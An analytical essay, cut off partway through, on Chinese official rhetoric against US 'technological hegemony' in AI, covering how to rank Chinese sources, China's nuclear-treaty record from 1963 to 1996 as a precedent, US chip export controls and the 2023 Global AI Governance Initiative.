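# Chinese official rhetoric against technological hegemony and exclusive AI blocs

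## Who speaks for China, and what the charge of hegemony means

Chinese officials accuse the United States of using chip export controls, alliances and warnings about the dangers of artificial intelligence to keep a monopoly on the most advanced AI. They call this technological hegemony (科技霸权, *keji baquan*), meaning the use of a lead in technology to dominate other states or block their development. In September 2026 the dispute extended to a safety proposal by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the US laboratory Anthropic, who called for slower AI development with the support of Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX. The Global Times, a Chinese state-backed tabloid, called the plan a "Cold War playbook" against China in an editorial, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026).

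### The technology in dispute

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so a model that qualified two years ago probably does not qualify now.

Compute is the computing power, mostly from specialised chips, that developers use to train and run models. In training, a developer passes huge quantities of text and other data through a model and adjusts its internal numbers, called parameters or "weights", until its outputs improve. The compute used in a training run is roughly the number of chips multiplied by the operations each one performs per second and the number of seconds they run. Both governments give attention to chips because few companies can make the best ones, and because a government can stop a chip at a border much more easily than it can stop an idea.

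An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download and run. Chinese officials usually call these models "open source", a looser description because developers often keep the training data and code private. Nobody can recall the weights once other people have copies.

In distillation, a developer sends a strong model many questions and trains a second model to produce similar answers, so that it acquires some of the first model's abilities. Laboratories routinely do this with their own models to get a small, cheap version of a large, expensive one. The dispute is over distilling a competitor's model without permission. On 8 September 2026 three US security agencies accused Chinese companies of doing so on an "industrial scale". China's commerce ministry answered the next day that the technique was neutral and common, and that US companies had distilled Chinese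 models extensively. Sinocism's *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory* (2026) gives the reply in Chinese and English.

### Ranking the voices

Foreign reporters often attribute the words of a ministry, a newspaper or a professor to "China". Analysts of Chinese politics weigh a comment by its issuer's place in the party and state hierarchy. The China Project's *Who speaks for the Chinese government?* (2017) explains this method for general readers. It dates from the Cold War, when outsiders had little other evidence. Alice Miller, a former CIA analyst and one of the method's leading practitioners, argues that its premises still hold despite sweeping changes in the Chinese press.

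**Leaders' speeches and published initiatives** carry the most weight. On AI, the main texts are the Global AI Governance Initiative, which President Xi Jinping announced in October 2023, and the Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025. In a speech at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in July 2026, Xi called for "extensive international cooperation" on AI. The phrase appeared in UK Parliament's *Oral questions* (2026) within days.

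Howard Wang (2025) explains in *Political Discourse, Debate, and Decisionmaking in the Chinese Communist Party*, a study for the US research organisation RAND, that Party leaders argue in internal channels, settle on a wording and only then publish it. The most authoritative texts are those the leadership approves collectively, such as Party Congress reports and five-year plans. A draft Congress report attracts several thousand suggested revisions over a year. This process produces *tifa* (提法), fixed political phrases that lower officials repeat word for word to show loyalty. When several ministries use the same phrase about American hegemony, they are probably following one line rather than making independent judgments.

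A published initiative shows what the leadership has agreed to support in public, and it gives other governments a text to hold China to. It is poor evidence of the debate that preceded it, which stays in internal channels, and it cannot show that the state will keep its promises. Counting words does not solve these problems. Some analysts emphasized that "security" appeared 91 times in the 2022 Party Congress report, up from 54 in the previous one. Wang points out that a 2012 article in the party's *Study Times* had warned readers against inferring priorities in this way.

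**Foreign and commerce ministry statements** make up most of the official record on AI. A remark at a press briefing ranks below a formal statement in the ministry's name, and a statement in the government's name outranks both. Most of the AI material ranks near the bottom. Xinhua's *AI not owned by major countries* (2026) reports that on 5 June 2026 the foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning, asked at a briefing about the global AI race, said that AI "should not be owned by major countries". Her colleague Guo Jiakun had used harsher language in April when asked about US accusations of intellectual property theft. Xinhua's *China urges US to stop technological coercion* (2026) takes its title from his answer.

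Such remarks are good evidence of the government's position on a given day and subject, but weaker evidence of what it will do. Xinhua's English-language report *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) quotes the commerce ministry's September reply on distillation, which promised "resolute countermeasures" if Washington acted against Chinese AI firms. This shows that the ministry made a threat, but not whether anyone had drawn up the measures. A ministry's denial also does not settle the facts. In July the ministry had answered a US accusation that the Chinese company Moonshot AI distilled American models to build its Kimi K3. *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, a translation by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, notes that the ministry both denied that Chinese companies had distilled US models and said that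 everyone distils.

The date and subject of a statement matter as much as the speaker's rank. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reported that the commerce ministry had called Amodei's essay "further proof" of American technological hegemony. The ministry did use words to that effect, but it was talking about the US advisory on distillation, on 9 September, three days before the essay appeared. The story drew on a Chinese report, Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), which gives the correct order of events. Without the ministry's statement, "Beijing" in the headline refers only to a tabloid and the researchers it interviewed.

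**People's Daily and Xinhua commentary** needs more careful reading because both outlets publish pieces that differ widely in authority. People's Daily is the newspaper of the Communist Party's Central Committee. Its editorials carry views that the Central Committee has approved, as do its "commentator" articles, which rank one step lower. A full editorial arguably outranks a ministry briefing, since the party stands above the government. The rest of the paper has no such standing. Specialists disagree about the foreign affairs column published under the pen name Zhong Sheng, a pun on "voice of China". Wang treats it as authoritative, if often alarmist. Michael Swaine, then at the Carnegie Endowment, first ranked it as quasi-authoritative but later as non-authoritative, though prominent, as The China Project records. It seems safest to read a Zhong Sheng article as the opinion of senior staff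 and as evidence of a theme the party wants in circulation, but not as the announcement of a decision.

Xinhua, the state news agency, often transmits statements from other bodies. A ministry's statement keeps the ministry's authority when Xinhua transmits it, but Xinhua's own commentaries have much less authority unless the agency marks them as authorised. Republication on websites makes an article's authority harder to judge. *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), on People's Daily Online, is the Global Times report republished under a Global Times label. It gained readers by appearing on the more senior paper's website, but no additional authority.

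**Global Times editorials** carry even less authority. The paper is a commercial subsidiary of People's Daily, and The China Project, citing Swaine, quotes Miller's judgment that nothing in it is authoritative in any meaningful sense. Foreign journalists still quote it constantly because it is quick and vivid, while official statements can take a day or two. Jessica Chen Weiss, a political scientist, told The China Project that the early pieces reveal the limits of acceptable debate and the nationalist pressure that the government is choosing to tolerate. On that reading, the "Cold War playbook" editorial shows that the argument was permissible in China, and perhaps welcome, but not that Chinese diplomats would refuse to discuss a slowdown.

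**Scholars in the state media** rank last as evidence of policy. Global Times' *AI should not be owned by major countries* (2026) prints Mao Ning's June remarks, followed by an interview with the economist Liu Gang, who observed that Chinese and American companies still cooperate on model development, open-source software and supply chains. Mao was speaking for the government, while Liu was giving his own views, a difference that a reader in a hurry could miss. Signed opinion articles also belong in this group. For example, *Governance walls shouldn't hold back the future of AI* (Wang and Zhang, 2026), published in China Daily, likened US limits on foreign access to Anthropic's models to Cold War tactics.

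Scholars may know a good deal about official thinking, and they can develop an argument that a spokesperson has to fit into two sentences. But reporters choose which scholars to call, and the state influences what those scholars tell foreigners. FPRI's *Hearing on China's Narratives Regarding National Security Policy* (2011) describes propaganda officials coordinating with the experts who speak most often to foreign media. That testimony is fifteen years old, and Xi has tightened control of the media since. If three professors agree in a Global Times article, that is therefore weak evidence of what Chinese experts think.

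### What "hegemony" means in Chinese

In English, "hegemon" can simply mean the leading power, and some international relations theorists think having one makes the world more stable. The Chinese *baquan* (霸权) has no such neutral sense in diplomacy. *Ba* was the title of the strongest lords of the Spring and Autumn period (roughly 770 to 476 BC), who led the other states by military force. The philosopher Mencius gave the word its moral connotation when he described the *ba* as a ruler who uses force while pretending to be benevolent, in contrast to the true king, who rules by virtue. Because the classical idea includes pretence, the word is useful to anyone who believes that a rival's talk of safety hides self-interest.

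"Hegemony" became a standard term in Chinese Communist diplomacy late in Mao Zedong's rule. In the Shanghai Communiqué of 1972, China and the United States declared that neither should seek hegemony in the Asia-Pacific region, a statement plainly aimed at the Soviet Union. Around the same time, Mao told the Chinese people to dig tunnels deep, store grain everywhere and never seek hegemony. The preamble to China's 1982 constitution commits the country to oppose "hegemonism" alongside imperialism and colonialism.

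Hegemony is different from superiority, for which Chinese has an ordinary word, *youshi* (优势), or advantage. In 1978 Beijing accused Vietnam, a much weaker country than China, of seeking "regional hegemony" over Cambodia and Laos. The accusation was about how Vietnam was treating its neighbours. Chinese officials make the same distinction in AI. In its July 2026 statement, the commerce ministry, MOFCOM, boasted that some Chinese models had already taken the lead in certain capabilities, and it called American threats of sanctions "AI hegemonism". Beijing needs the distinction because it wants to lead in AI and has promised never to be a hegemon.

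The charge of hegemony is hard to rebut. It concerns how Washington uses America's technological lead, so showing that American companies earned that lead fairly does not answer it. And because the same export control could serve security, commercial advantage or domination, the two sides soon end up arguing about motive, about which neither can prove much.

The other stock phrase, "Cold War mentality", is a charge of thinking in hostile blocs. In *Analysing the US-China “AI Cold War” Narrative*, a review of academic and policy writing, He and Heeks find that Beijing uses the phrase against US policies that limit Chinese firms' access to technology, supply chains and investment. They trace "AI cold war" to the American magazine *Wired* in 2018. Chinese officials reject talk of a new cold war as a smear, but He and Heeks suspect that the officials' own use of "Cold War mentality" has helped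 to spread the idea.

### Three complaints under one word

"Technological hegemony" usually bundles together three grievances.

The most concrete charge is that the United States stops Chinese companies from buying advanced chips, chipmaking machines, or access to data centres that contain such chips. The commerce ministry made this charge in its September statement, using the phrase "monopoly on computing power" (算力垄断). The remedy would be for Washington to allow these sales.

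The complaint about exclusion from rule-making is procedural. It is that Western states or companies write AI standards in forums where China and most developing countries have no seat, then present them as universal. The Global Times editors made this charge when they accused Amodei of trying to "exclude China from the global AI governance system", in a translation carried by The Straits Times. At the highest level, the Initiative opposes "exclusive groups" that obstruct other countries' AI development. Giving the excluded countries a say in the rules, preferably at the United Nations, would resolve this complaint.

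Monopoly of benefits concerns who gains once the technology exists. The commerce ministry alleged in September that Washington wanted to turn global AI resources into the preserve of "a handful of companies", in Sinocism's translation, so that other countries could not share in the results. This complaint has the widest appeal, because even a government with no hope of training a frontier model can want cheap access to one. The proposed remedies are open-weight models and capacity-building, which means helping developing countries acquire the skills, computing power, data and models they need.

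Any one of the three can change without the others. Washington could invite Beijing to help draft every rule and still block chip sales to China. An American laboratory could publish its best model's weights, which would spread the benefits without changing export controls or rule-making. The evidence also differs. Chip controls are set out in public law, but a monopoly of benefits is much harder to establish when, as MOFCOM itself argued in July, Chinese companies release models very close behind the American frontier and nearly 200 US start-ups want to keep using them. The ministry therefore has a stronger case that Washington wants such a monopoly than that it has one.

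### A Western-led halt in outline

In a Western-led halt, the United States and its allies would draft an agreement to stop frontier AI development, then ask or pressure others to join. No such agreement exists. A workable version would probably need four parts.

It would limit training, most simply by capping the compute that a developer may use in one run. A cap would be hard to enforce if nobody knew who had the chips, so the parties would also have to register large stocks, license sales and watch for smuggling. Inspectors would need to check that data centres were keeping to the cap by visiting them, reading power and usage records, or using monitoring devices on the chips. Members would also want leverage over states that stayed outside, since one large country that kept training could overtake everyone who had stopped. Most obviously, they could refuse to supply those states with chips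 and cloud services, and impose sanctions if that failed.

The halt is Western-led because the allies settle the text, including the level of the cap and the penalties for refusing it, before China sees a draft. The four provisions are not Western in themselves. Washington and Beijing could negotiate them together from the start, and the result might restrict American laboratories just as tightly.

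## 1963 to 1996: China's charge of monopoly against nuclear treaties

On 25 July 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union, which all had nuclear weapons, concluded the Partial Test Ban Treaty in Moscow. They had drafted it without China, and they then asked the rest of the world to sign it. The treaty prohibited nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but permitted them underground. China was building a bomb and had not yet tested one. Time's *The Nonsigners* reported that the US State Department expected more than 100 countries to sign. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev called the treaty "a referendum on all continents".

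China refused to sign the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty and accused the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain of protecting a nuclear monopoly. It later joined two other nuclear treaties that also grew out of great-power bargaining, so this precedent for the charge of monopoly has a known outcome.

### The statement of 31 July 1963

Beijing replied within a week with a government statement, which carried more authority than one from a ministry. *Agreement to Disagree* (1963), a hostile report in Taiwan Today that calls the Chinese position "haughty and irrational", quotes the statement at length. The Chinese government called the treaty "a big fraud to fool the people of the world" and said it was unthinkable for China to take part.

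Beijing argued that the treaty separated an end to testing from an end to the weapons themselves. The three powers could go on making, stockpiling and using nuclear weapons, and the treaty made this look legitimate. It would therefore restrain the countries that had no bomb. Beijing said the three were trying to "consolidate their nuclear monopoly" and to bind the hands of the countries they threatened.

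China directed much of its anger at Moscow. The Soviet Union had agreed in 1957 to help China develop nuclear weapons and, by the Chinese account, broke the agreement in June 1959. Before the test ban treaty, China sent the Soviet government a series of memoranda warning it not to accept, on China's behalf, any obligation to refrain from making nuclear weapons. China thought the Soviet Union had done roughly this by agreeing to the treaty.

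Premier Zhou Enlai set out the argument more fully on 5 September to visitors from a Kenyan nationalist party, in a conversation recorded in the Wilson Center's *Zhou Enlai's Discussion with a Kenyan African National Federation Delegation (Excerpt)* (1963). The nuclear powers could stop testing in the atmosphere, he said, because they already had the essential data. The United States could still give weapons or technical data to its allies, and he claimed it had offered data to France. It had also carried out three underground tests since the signing ceremony on 5 August. Zhou argued that a country without the bomb that signed the treaty gave up its right to have one and remained open to nuclear blackmail.

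Zhou overstated that last point, since the treaty did not forbid any country to own a bomb. It did ban atmospheric tests, which are the easiest kind for a beginner, and China's first explosion would be in the atmosphere. The conversation shows that Chinese leaders used the monopoly argument in private as well as in broadcasts. But Zhou was trying to win over a foreign delegation, so it is weaker evidence of what he said to his colleagues.

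The government's counter-proposal was much more ambitious than the treaty. Zhou sent it to heads of government on 2 August in a letter that Peking Review (1963) printed in full. All countries would declare that they would prohibit and destroy nuclear weapons "completely, thoroughly, totally and resolutely", and a conference of every head of government would discuss how. Four measures would come first:

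- Every country would dismantle its military bases on foreign soil and bring home its nuclear weapons.
- Governments would set up nuclear-free zones in Central Europe, Africa, Latin America and an Asian and Pacific region that included the United States and the Soviet Union.
- No country would import or export nuclear weapons or the data needed to make them.
- All nuclear tests would stop, including those underground.

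The proposal would have demanded most from other countries. China had no nuclear weapons to destroy, while the United States would have lost all its overseas bases, including those with no nuclear role. It is hard to believe that anyone in Beijing expected Washington to agree. But the proposed ban on all tests would have restricted China more than the treaty it was denouncing, since it would have stopped the Chinese programme before its first explosion. Either the government was willing to accept that restriction as part of general disarmament, or it felt sure that nobody would accept the proposal.

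The replies partly supported the Chinese complaint by showing that both superpowers preferred a China without nuclear weapons. NZPA-Reuter's *U.S. Rejects China's Collusion Charge* reported that in August the State Department denied colluding with Moscow to keep China from getting the bomb, but said that preventing the spread of nuclear weapons was US policy. According to a US government analysis held by the National Security Archive, the Soviets were arguing publicly against a Chinese bomb for the first time, with much the same arguments as the Americans. In *A Reply to Peking* (1963), the Soviet government conceded that a complete ban would be better but defended the partial one as useful. Both superpowers could have preferred a China without nuclear weapons because they feared nuclear war, because they liked their advantage, or for both reasons.

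### A nuclear power outside the treaties

In October 1963 Foreign Minister Chen Yi told Japanese reporters that China would need several years before it could test a bomb. He insisted that the country needed modern weapons even if it had to do without trousers, according to NZPA-Reuter's *Bomb for China*. China tested a bomb less than a year later, on 16 October 1964.

In its *Statement of the Government of the People's Republic of China* (1964), issued the same day, Beijing repeated the charge of fraud and said it had built the bomb to break the nuclear monopoly and eventually to eliminate nuclear weapons. It argued that while only a few states had the weapon, they could threaten the rest and had no reason to give it up. Once their opponents had it too, the argument went, the threats would lose force and a complete ban would become more likely. China also promised never to use nuclear weapons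 first, and proposed that the nuclear powers pledge not to use them as a first step.

In June 1966 People's Daily disclosed that the American ambassador had asked whether China would consider a mutual no-first-use agreement in connection with the 1963 test ban treaty. The New Zealand Press Association's *Limited Test Ban* reported that the newspaper called the offer "a fraud" to draw China into the treaty. China never signed it, though it conducted no atmospheric tests after 1980.

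The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) raised the question of monopoly more directly. It opened for signature on 1 July 1968 and entered into force on 5 March 1970, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT)* (2026). Under the treaty, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. States that have them may keep them for the time being, but must not help others get them and must negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. Article IX defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. China qualified because it had done so more than two years before that date.

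China attacked the treaty even though it offered China a permanent place among the privileged states. Qiao Guanhua, a vice foreign minister, addressed the subject at the United Nations on 24 November 1971, a month after the People's Republic took over China's seat (UN General Assembly, *1995th Plenary Meeting*, 1971). He described both treaties as camouflage for the superpowers' arms expansion and summed up their main idea as "Only I can have nuclear weapons; you are not allowed to have nuclear weapons." He said China had a few nuclear weapons but would "never join the so-called club of nuclear Powers" or negotiate behind the backs of countries that had none.

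Qiao was speaking against a Soviet proposal for a world disarmament conference. China had been calling for a world conference since 1963, but he asked the Assembly not to vote on the Soviet proposal. He objected that the proposed conference had no clear aim and would become a club for endless talk. He wanted the superpowers to start by renouncing first use of nuclear weapons and withdrawing their nuclear forces from abroad.

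According to *China and Non-Proliferation*, an article in The National Interest, China's declared policy in the 1960s was to support the spread of nuclear weapons as a way of "breaking the hegemony of the superpowers". The article says that in the 1980s China directly supported Pakistan's weapons programme and did other things that would have clearly violated the NPT if China had been a member.

The change came gradually. According to a list kept by its Ministry of Foreign Affairs, China signed the protocols to the South Pacific nuclear-free zone in 1987 and an inspection agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency in 1988. It joined the convention on protecting nuclear material in 1989 and the treaty against placing nuclear weapons on the seabed in 1991. On 9 March 1992 it acceded to the NPT as a recognised nuclear-weapon state. France, which had also stayed out of both treaties,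 followed on 3 August. The US State Department noted in *Accession by France to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty* (1992) that all five nuclear-weapon states recognised by the NPT were now members.

Negotiations for a complete ban on testing followed. China had declared in October 1993 that it favoured such a treaty, and it kept testing during the talks. In *Statement by the Spokesman of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs* (1995), the Chinese ministry defended a test that August by saying that China had shown "utmost restraint" and tested very little. China tested again on 8 June 1996 and for the last time on 29 July, then announced a moratorium starting the next day. On 24 September it became the second country to sign the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT), after the United States. Neither country has ratified it. According to a table by NTI, a US non-profit organisation, the treaty cannot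 enter into force without China's ratification. It was still not in force in April 2026.

### Why the position changed

One explanation is that China's talk of monopoly was a cover for catching up. On this view, China objected to any limit that would have stopped its programme, and dropped the objection when it no longer needed to test. The dates fit very well. China rejected a test ban in 1963, fifteen months before its first explosion, and accepted one in 1996, less than two months after its last. The moratorium announcement, the Chinese government's *中华人民共和国政府声明全文* (1996), comes close to saying so when it states that China had built a lean and effective nuclear force for self-defence after more than thirty years of work. The memoranda to Moscow and Chen Yi's remark about trousers also show how much the leadership wanted the bomb.

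The need for time to build its own bomb does not explain why China waited almost 24 years to join the NPT. The treaty set no limit on the arsenals of recognised nuclear-weapon states and did not stop them testing, so China could have joined in 1968 and kept every weapon it had. China may, however, have wanted to stay free to help Pakistan.

Another explanation is that China sincerely objected to unequal terms. The terms were unequal, since the NPT recognizes as nuclear-weapon states only those that had tested a device before 1967. China also kept making some of its demands long after it joined the treaty. In a 2024 paper, sixty years after China first pledged no first use, its Ministry of Foreign Affairs was still urging the five nuclear-weapon states to negotiate a treaty on mutual no-first-use. Even China's help to Pakistan, though alarming, is consistent with a belief that the monopoly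 should end.

But China joined the NPT with Article IX unchanged, which suggests that unequal terms were not its deciding objection. By 2011 the foreign ministry, in *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, was calling the treaty that Qiao had condemned the "cornerstone" of the non-proliferation regime. In 2017, when most of the world's governments met to negotiate the total prohibition that Beijing had demanded in 1963, China stayed away. According to APLN's *China and the Nuclear Weapons Prohibition Treaty* (2017), China was the only one of the five NPT nuclear-weapon states that had not voted against starting the talks, and its foreign ministry said its goal was fundamentally in line with that of the negotiating governments. This response was warmer than Washington's but did not commit China to anything.

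The remaining explanation is that China's interests and diplomatic standing changed. In 1963 it was outside the United Nations, at odds with both superpowers and without a bomb. By 1992 it had a permanent seat on the Security Council, a modest arsenal and a growing stake in trade and foreign technology. More countries with nuclear weapons now meant more risk for China, and the Soviet Union, one of the two superpowers it had accused, no longer existed. The smaller agreements between 1987 and 1991 support this reading, because none of them followed directly from a new weapon or test. France's accession a few months after China's also supports it, since China would have been the only recognised nuclear power outside the treaty if it had not joined.

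*China and the CTBT Negotiations*, a sympathetic study published at Stanford University, gives similar reasons for the 1996 moratorium. According to the study, China wanted other governments to believe that it would sign, and wanted to adapt to a trend towards cooperation and smaller arsenals. China stopped testing when it thought it had enough experience, although it had carried out only 45 tests and the United States more than 1,000. Signing would put China at a disadvantage, because a permanent stop would preserve this large gap.

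This explanation can fit almost any evidence, which weakens it. Some of the evidence also comes from Chinese accounts written afterwards, and governments tend to present a change in their interests as a change in their understanding. The state broadcaster's *27 years on, China is still committed to the NPT treaty*, for instance, attributes the shift to changed circumstances and to a realisation in the 1980s that the treaty was "essentially beneficial to world peace and development".

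The evidence suggests that China's need to test nuclear weapons best explains its position on the test bans, and that changes in its interests and standing best explain its entry into the NPT. China's complaint about the treaties' unequal terms was accurate and probably sincere, but the complaint did not decide when China joined or what terms it accepted.

### How far the precedent applies to AI

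The nuclear record shows that a Chinese charge of monopoly need not be a permanent refusal, but it gives little reason to expect Beijing to join a restraint on AI quickly. China joined the NPT 28 years after the 1963 statement, when it already had the bomb, and it did so with the legal status of a nuclear-weapon state. Nobody tested whether China would have accepted limits earlier if the three powers had invited it to help write them, and one case could not settle that question anyway.

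China had no bomb in 1963, whereas its AI companies already release models close behind the American frontier. That might make a freeze more acceptable to Beijing, because it would preserve a smaller gap, or less acceptable, because China could hope to close the gap soon. The test ban also let the nuclear powers keep improving their weapons through underground tests, which gave Beijing its best argument against it. The same objection would not apply to a halt to frontier AI that also stopped American laboratories, unless they could continue the work in secret or keep using stronger models they had already trained.

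## 2018 to October 2023: chip export controls and the Global AI Governance Initiative

The United States did not need China's agreement to control AI chips, as the nuclear powers had when they wanted China to sign their treaties, because it could forbid companies to sell the chips. Between 2018 and October 2023, Washington went from restricting particular Chinese companies to restricting a whole class of chips for the entire country. The day after Washington tightened the chip rules in 2023, Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative, which set out how China wanted the world to govern AI.

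### From Huawei to a whole country

The chip export controls rest on the Export Control Reform Act, which Congress passed in 2018. Since the early Cold War, American export law had mainly covered goods with clear military uses and, secondarily, civilian goods that could strengthen an adversary's industry. The Foreign Service Journal (2025) notes that the 2018 act added other aims, including a stronger US industrial base and the promotion of human rights. Under the act, national security also requires the United States to keep its leadership in science, technology, engineering and manufacturing. American law made this link between security and technological leadership before the dispute with China over AI chips began.

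The first Trump administration mostly restricted individual firms, notably Huawei, the Chinese maker of phones and network equipment, according to *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), which compares the controls with those of the Cold War. In May 2019 the Commerce Department put Huawei on the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that American companies may not supply without a licence. In 2020 it extended the restriction to many chips that foreign factories made with American technology. This hurt Huawei badly because its best chips came from Taiwan.

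Washington also pressured other governments. *Sino-US S&T Frictions and Transnational Knowledge Flows* (2025), a study based on patent data, describes a "Clean Network" programme for telecoms operators, cloud services and undersea cables, and a campaign to persuade other countries to abandon Chinese 5G equipment. Beijing thus had some reason to complain about American-led blocs before AI chips became the main dispute.

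The Biden administration shifted the focus of export controls from firms to technologies. In late August 2022 it sent Nvidia and AMD, the leading American designers of AI chips, notices limiting what they could export, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's client note *BIS Implements New Semiconductor- and Supercomputer-related Export Controls and End-Use Controls* (2022). General rules followed on 7 October.

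### What the rules controlled

The test for a controlled chip appears in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). The bureau is the part of the Commerce Department that licenses exports. A chip needed a licence for China if it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more and also had a processing score of at least 4,800. The score is a simple product:

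score = trillions of operations per second × bit length of each operation

Bit length is the number of binary digits in the numbers a chip processes. Chips perform more operations per second on shorter numbers, so multiplying operations per second by bit length puts different designs on one scale. In the bureau's example, a chip reaches 4,800 with 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits or 300 trillion at 16 bits.

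The bureau included the transfer rate because developers train large models on thousands of chips at once, and the chips must keep exchanging results. But the rule had an obvious loophole, because chipmakers could comply by slowing only the connections between chips. Nvidia did this with the A800 and H800, which it designed for Chinese customers and gave much the same processing power as its best chips.

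The chip test was only one part of the package. According to the rule and a press release, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), exporters also needed licences for:

- goods for Chinese factories making advanced logic chips at 16 or 14 nanometres or below, DRAM memory at 18 nanometres or less, or flash memory with at least 128 layers;
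- chips and other listed goods for Chinese supercomputers, which the bureau defined as machines capable of 100 petaflops (100,000 trillion calculations a second) at high precision within 41,600 cubic feet;
- a wider range of foreign-made goods for 28 Chinese organisations already on the Entity List.

American citizens and residents also needed a licence to help advanced Chinese chip factories, even when the goods were not American. The bureau would review most applications for advanced chips with a "presumption of denial". It said it would judge applications for chipmaking equipment case by case if the factory in China belonged to an American company or one from a friendly country.

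On 17 October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security closed the gap Nvidia had used. It stopped using the transfer rate as a criterion and added performance density, which is the processing score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Without this measure, a buyer could have combined many small chips to do the work of a restricted one. The bureau's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) sets two levels of control.

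| Date and level | Chips covered |
|---|---|
| October 2022, licence | Score of 4,800 or more, and transfer rate of 600 gigabytes per second or more |
| October 2023, licence | Score of 4,800 or more; or score of 1,600 or more with density of 5.92 or more |
| October 2023, advance notice | Score from 2,400 to below 4,800 with density from 1.6 to below 5.92; or score of 1,600 or more with density from 3.2 to below 5.92 |

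For a data-centre chip scoring 1,600, a third of the main threshold, the rules depended on the chip's area. At 250 square millimetres, its density was 6.4 and the exporter needed a licence. At 400 square millimetres, its density was 4 and the exporter had to notify the government, which had 25 days to decide whether to demand a licence. At 600 square millimetres, its density was about 2.7 and neither requirement applied. Chips for games and other consumer products were exempt below a score of 4,800, and above it the exporter could usually notify the government.

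The Bureau of Industry and Security's summary of the new rules, *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023), announced that the licence requirement would also apply anywhere in the world to companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in China. The rules extended the presumption of denial to Macau and the 21 other countries under US arms embargoes. The bureau also required licences for exports to some further countries, normally with a presumption of approval, because it feared that chips would pass through them to China. It had learned that Chinese companies were using restricted chips in foreign data centres too, and it asked for public comments on how to regulate such remote access.

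In both years the bureau justified the controls on military and human rights grounds. In 2022 it wrote that China was using advanced computing to speed up military planning, run autonomous systems, and improve the design of nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles. It also wrote that Chinese authorities were using AI to monitor citizens. In 2023 the bureau added a concern about frontier AI, arguing that the largest models could improve weapons design and battlefield decisions.

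### The origin of "small yard, high fence"

Five days after the 2022 rules, Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, gave the policy its slogan, "small yard, high fence". In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, Sullivan (2022) said at Georgetown University that people at think tanks and universities had been talking about this approach for years and that the government was "now implementing it". The yard is the set of technologies under control, and the fence is how strictly the government controls them. Sullivan placed "chokepoints for foundational technologies" inside the yard and called the new chip restrictions "carefully tailored".

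*Sino-US S&T Frictions* credits the phrase to Samm Sacks, an American think-tank researcher, in 2019, but the idea is older. Goodman (2020), in *Higher or Weaker Walls Over Sensitive U.S. Arms Exports?*, recalls that the Obama administration promised "higher walls around fewer, more critical items" when it reformed arms exports between 2010 and 2013. Its defence secretary, Robert Gates, complained that the government controlled too much. The image was first used to argue for a shorter list, but Sullivan used it to reassure businesses and allies while he made the list longer. He used it again in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on Renewing American Economic Leadership* (April 2023), where he also defended the controls as tailored.

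Chinese state media first attacked the policy in more familiar terms. In November 2022 Lamb (2022), a commentator on the website of the state broadcaster CGTN, answered Sullivan with the charge of "Cold War mentality". By July 2023 state media were criticizing the slogan itself. Meng and Xu-Pan (2023), in *A closer look at US 'small yard and high fence' policy*, interviewed the political scientist Yan Xuetong for China Daily. They distinguished the policy from a straightforward "decoupling" from China's economy and said it seemed designed to hold back Chinese high technology and disrupt international collaboration. This partly accepts the American description of the policy as narrow, since narrow restrictions can still be intended to stop a rival.

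Chinese officials now use the phrase "small yard, high fence" as a criticism, but an academic's interview does not show when they adopted it. In the Initiative, the leadership made the complaint in its own words and did not use the phrase.

### Was the announcement an answer to Washington?

Xi announced the Initiative on the morning of 18 October 2023, in a speech opening the third Belt and Road Forum in Beijing. The forum is a summit for countries in China's overseas infrastructure programme, so many of his listeners represented developing countries. International Business Times pointed out that the speech came a day after the new American chip rules. Beijing was 12 hours ahead of Washington, where it was still the evening of 17 October, the day the Commerce Department announced the rules.

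There is little evidence that the Initiative was planned as a reply to the American rules, though it looks like one. The Initiative does not mention the rules, and the Commerce Department's announcement does not mention the Initiative. Chinese officials could hardly have drafted a text covering topics from data privacy to the United Nations overnight, especially since Chinese leaders usually settle their wording internally first. The American rule's docket number, 231013-0248, appears to include the date 13 October, which suggests that its text was also largely ready before the week began.

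China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), published on the day of the speech, lists the Initiative's "core components" but leaves out the line on monopolies and coercive measures. The Chinese might have sharpened a sentence at the last minute, but the omission would be strange if the purpose was to retaliate against the new rules. Beijing had also been under the 2022 controls for a year and needed no new provocation. Most likely, both governments were working to their own timetables, and China was objecting to the policy as a whole.

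### What the Initiative asks for

The full English text of the *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, has a short introduction and eleven clauses. In the introduction, the ministry describes AI as a source of huge opportunities and unpredictable risks, and asks countries to give equal weight to development and security. Most of the clauses set out what governments and developers "should" do, as proposals that create no legal duties.

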